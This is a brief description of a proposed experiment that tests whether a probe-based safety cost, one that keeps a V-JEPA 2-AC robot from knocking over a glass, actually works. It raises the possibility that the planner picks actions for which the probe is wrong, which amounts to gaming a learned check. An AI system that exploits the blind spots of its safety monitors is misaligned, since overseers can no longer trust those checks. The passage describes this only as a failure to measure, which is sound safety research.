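Researchers could measure how much a readable rule helps by putting a glass on the table in front of a robot controlled by V-JEPA 2-AC and adding a cost based on a probe for the glass's position. They would first test the probe on random movements, then count how often the robot knocks over the glass with and without the rule. If the probe was accurate on random movements but the robot still knocked over the glass when using the rule, the planner was probably choosing actions for which the probe was wrong.
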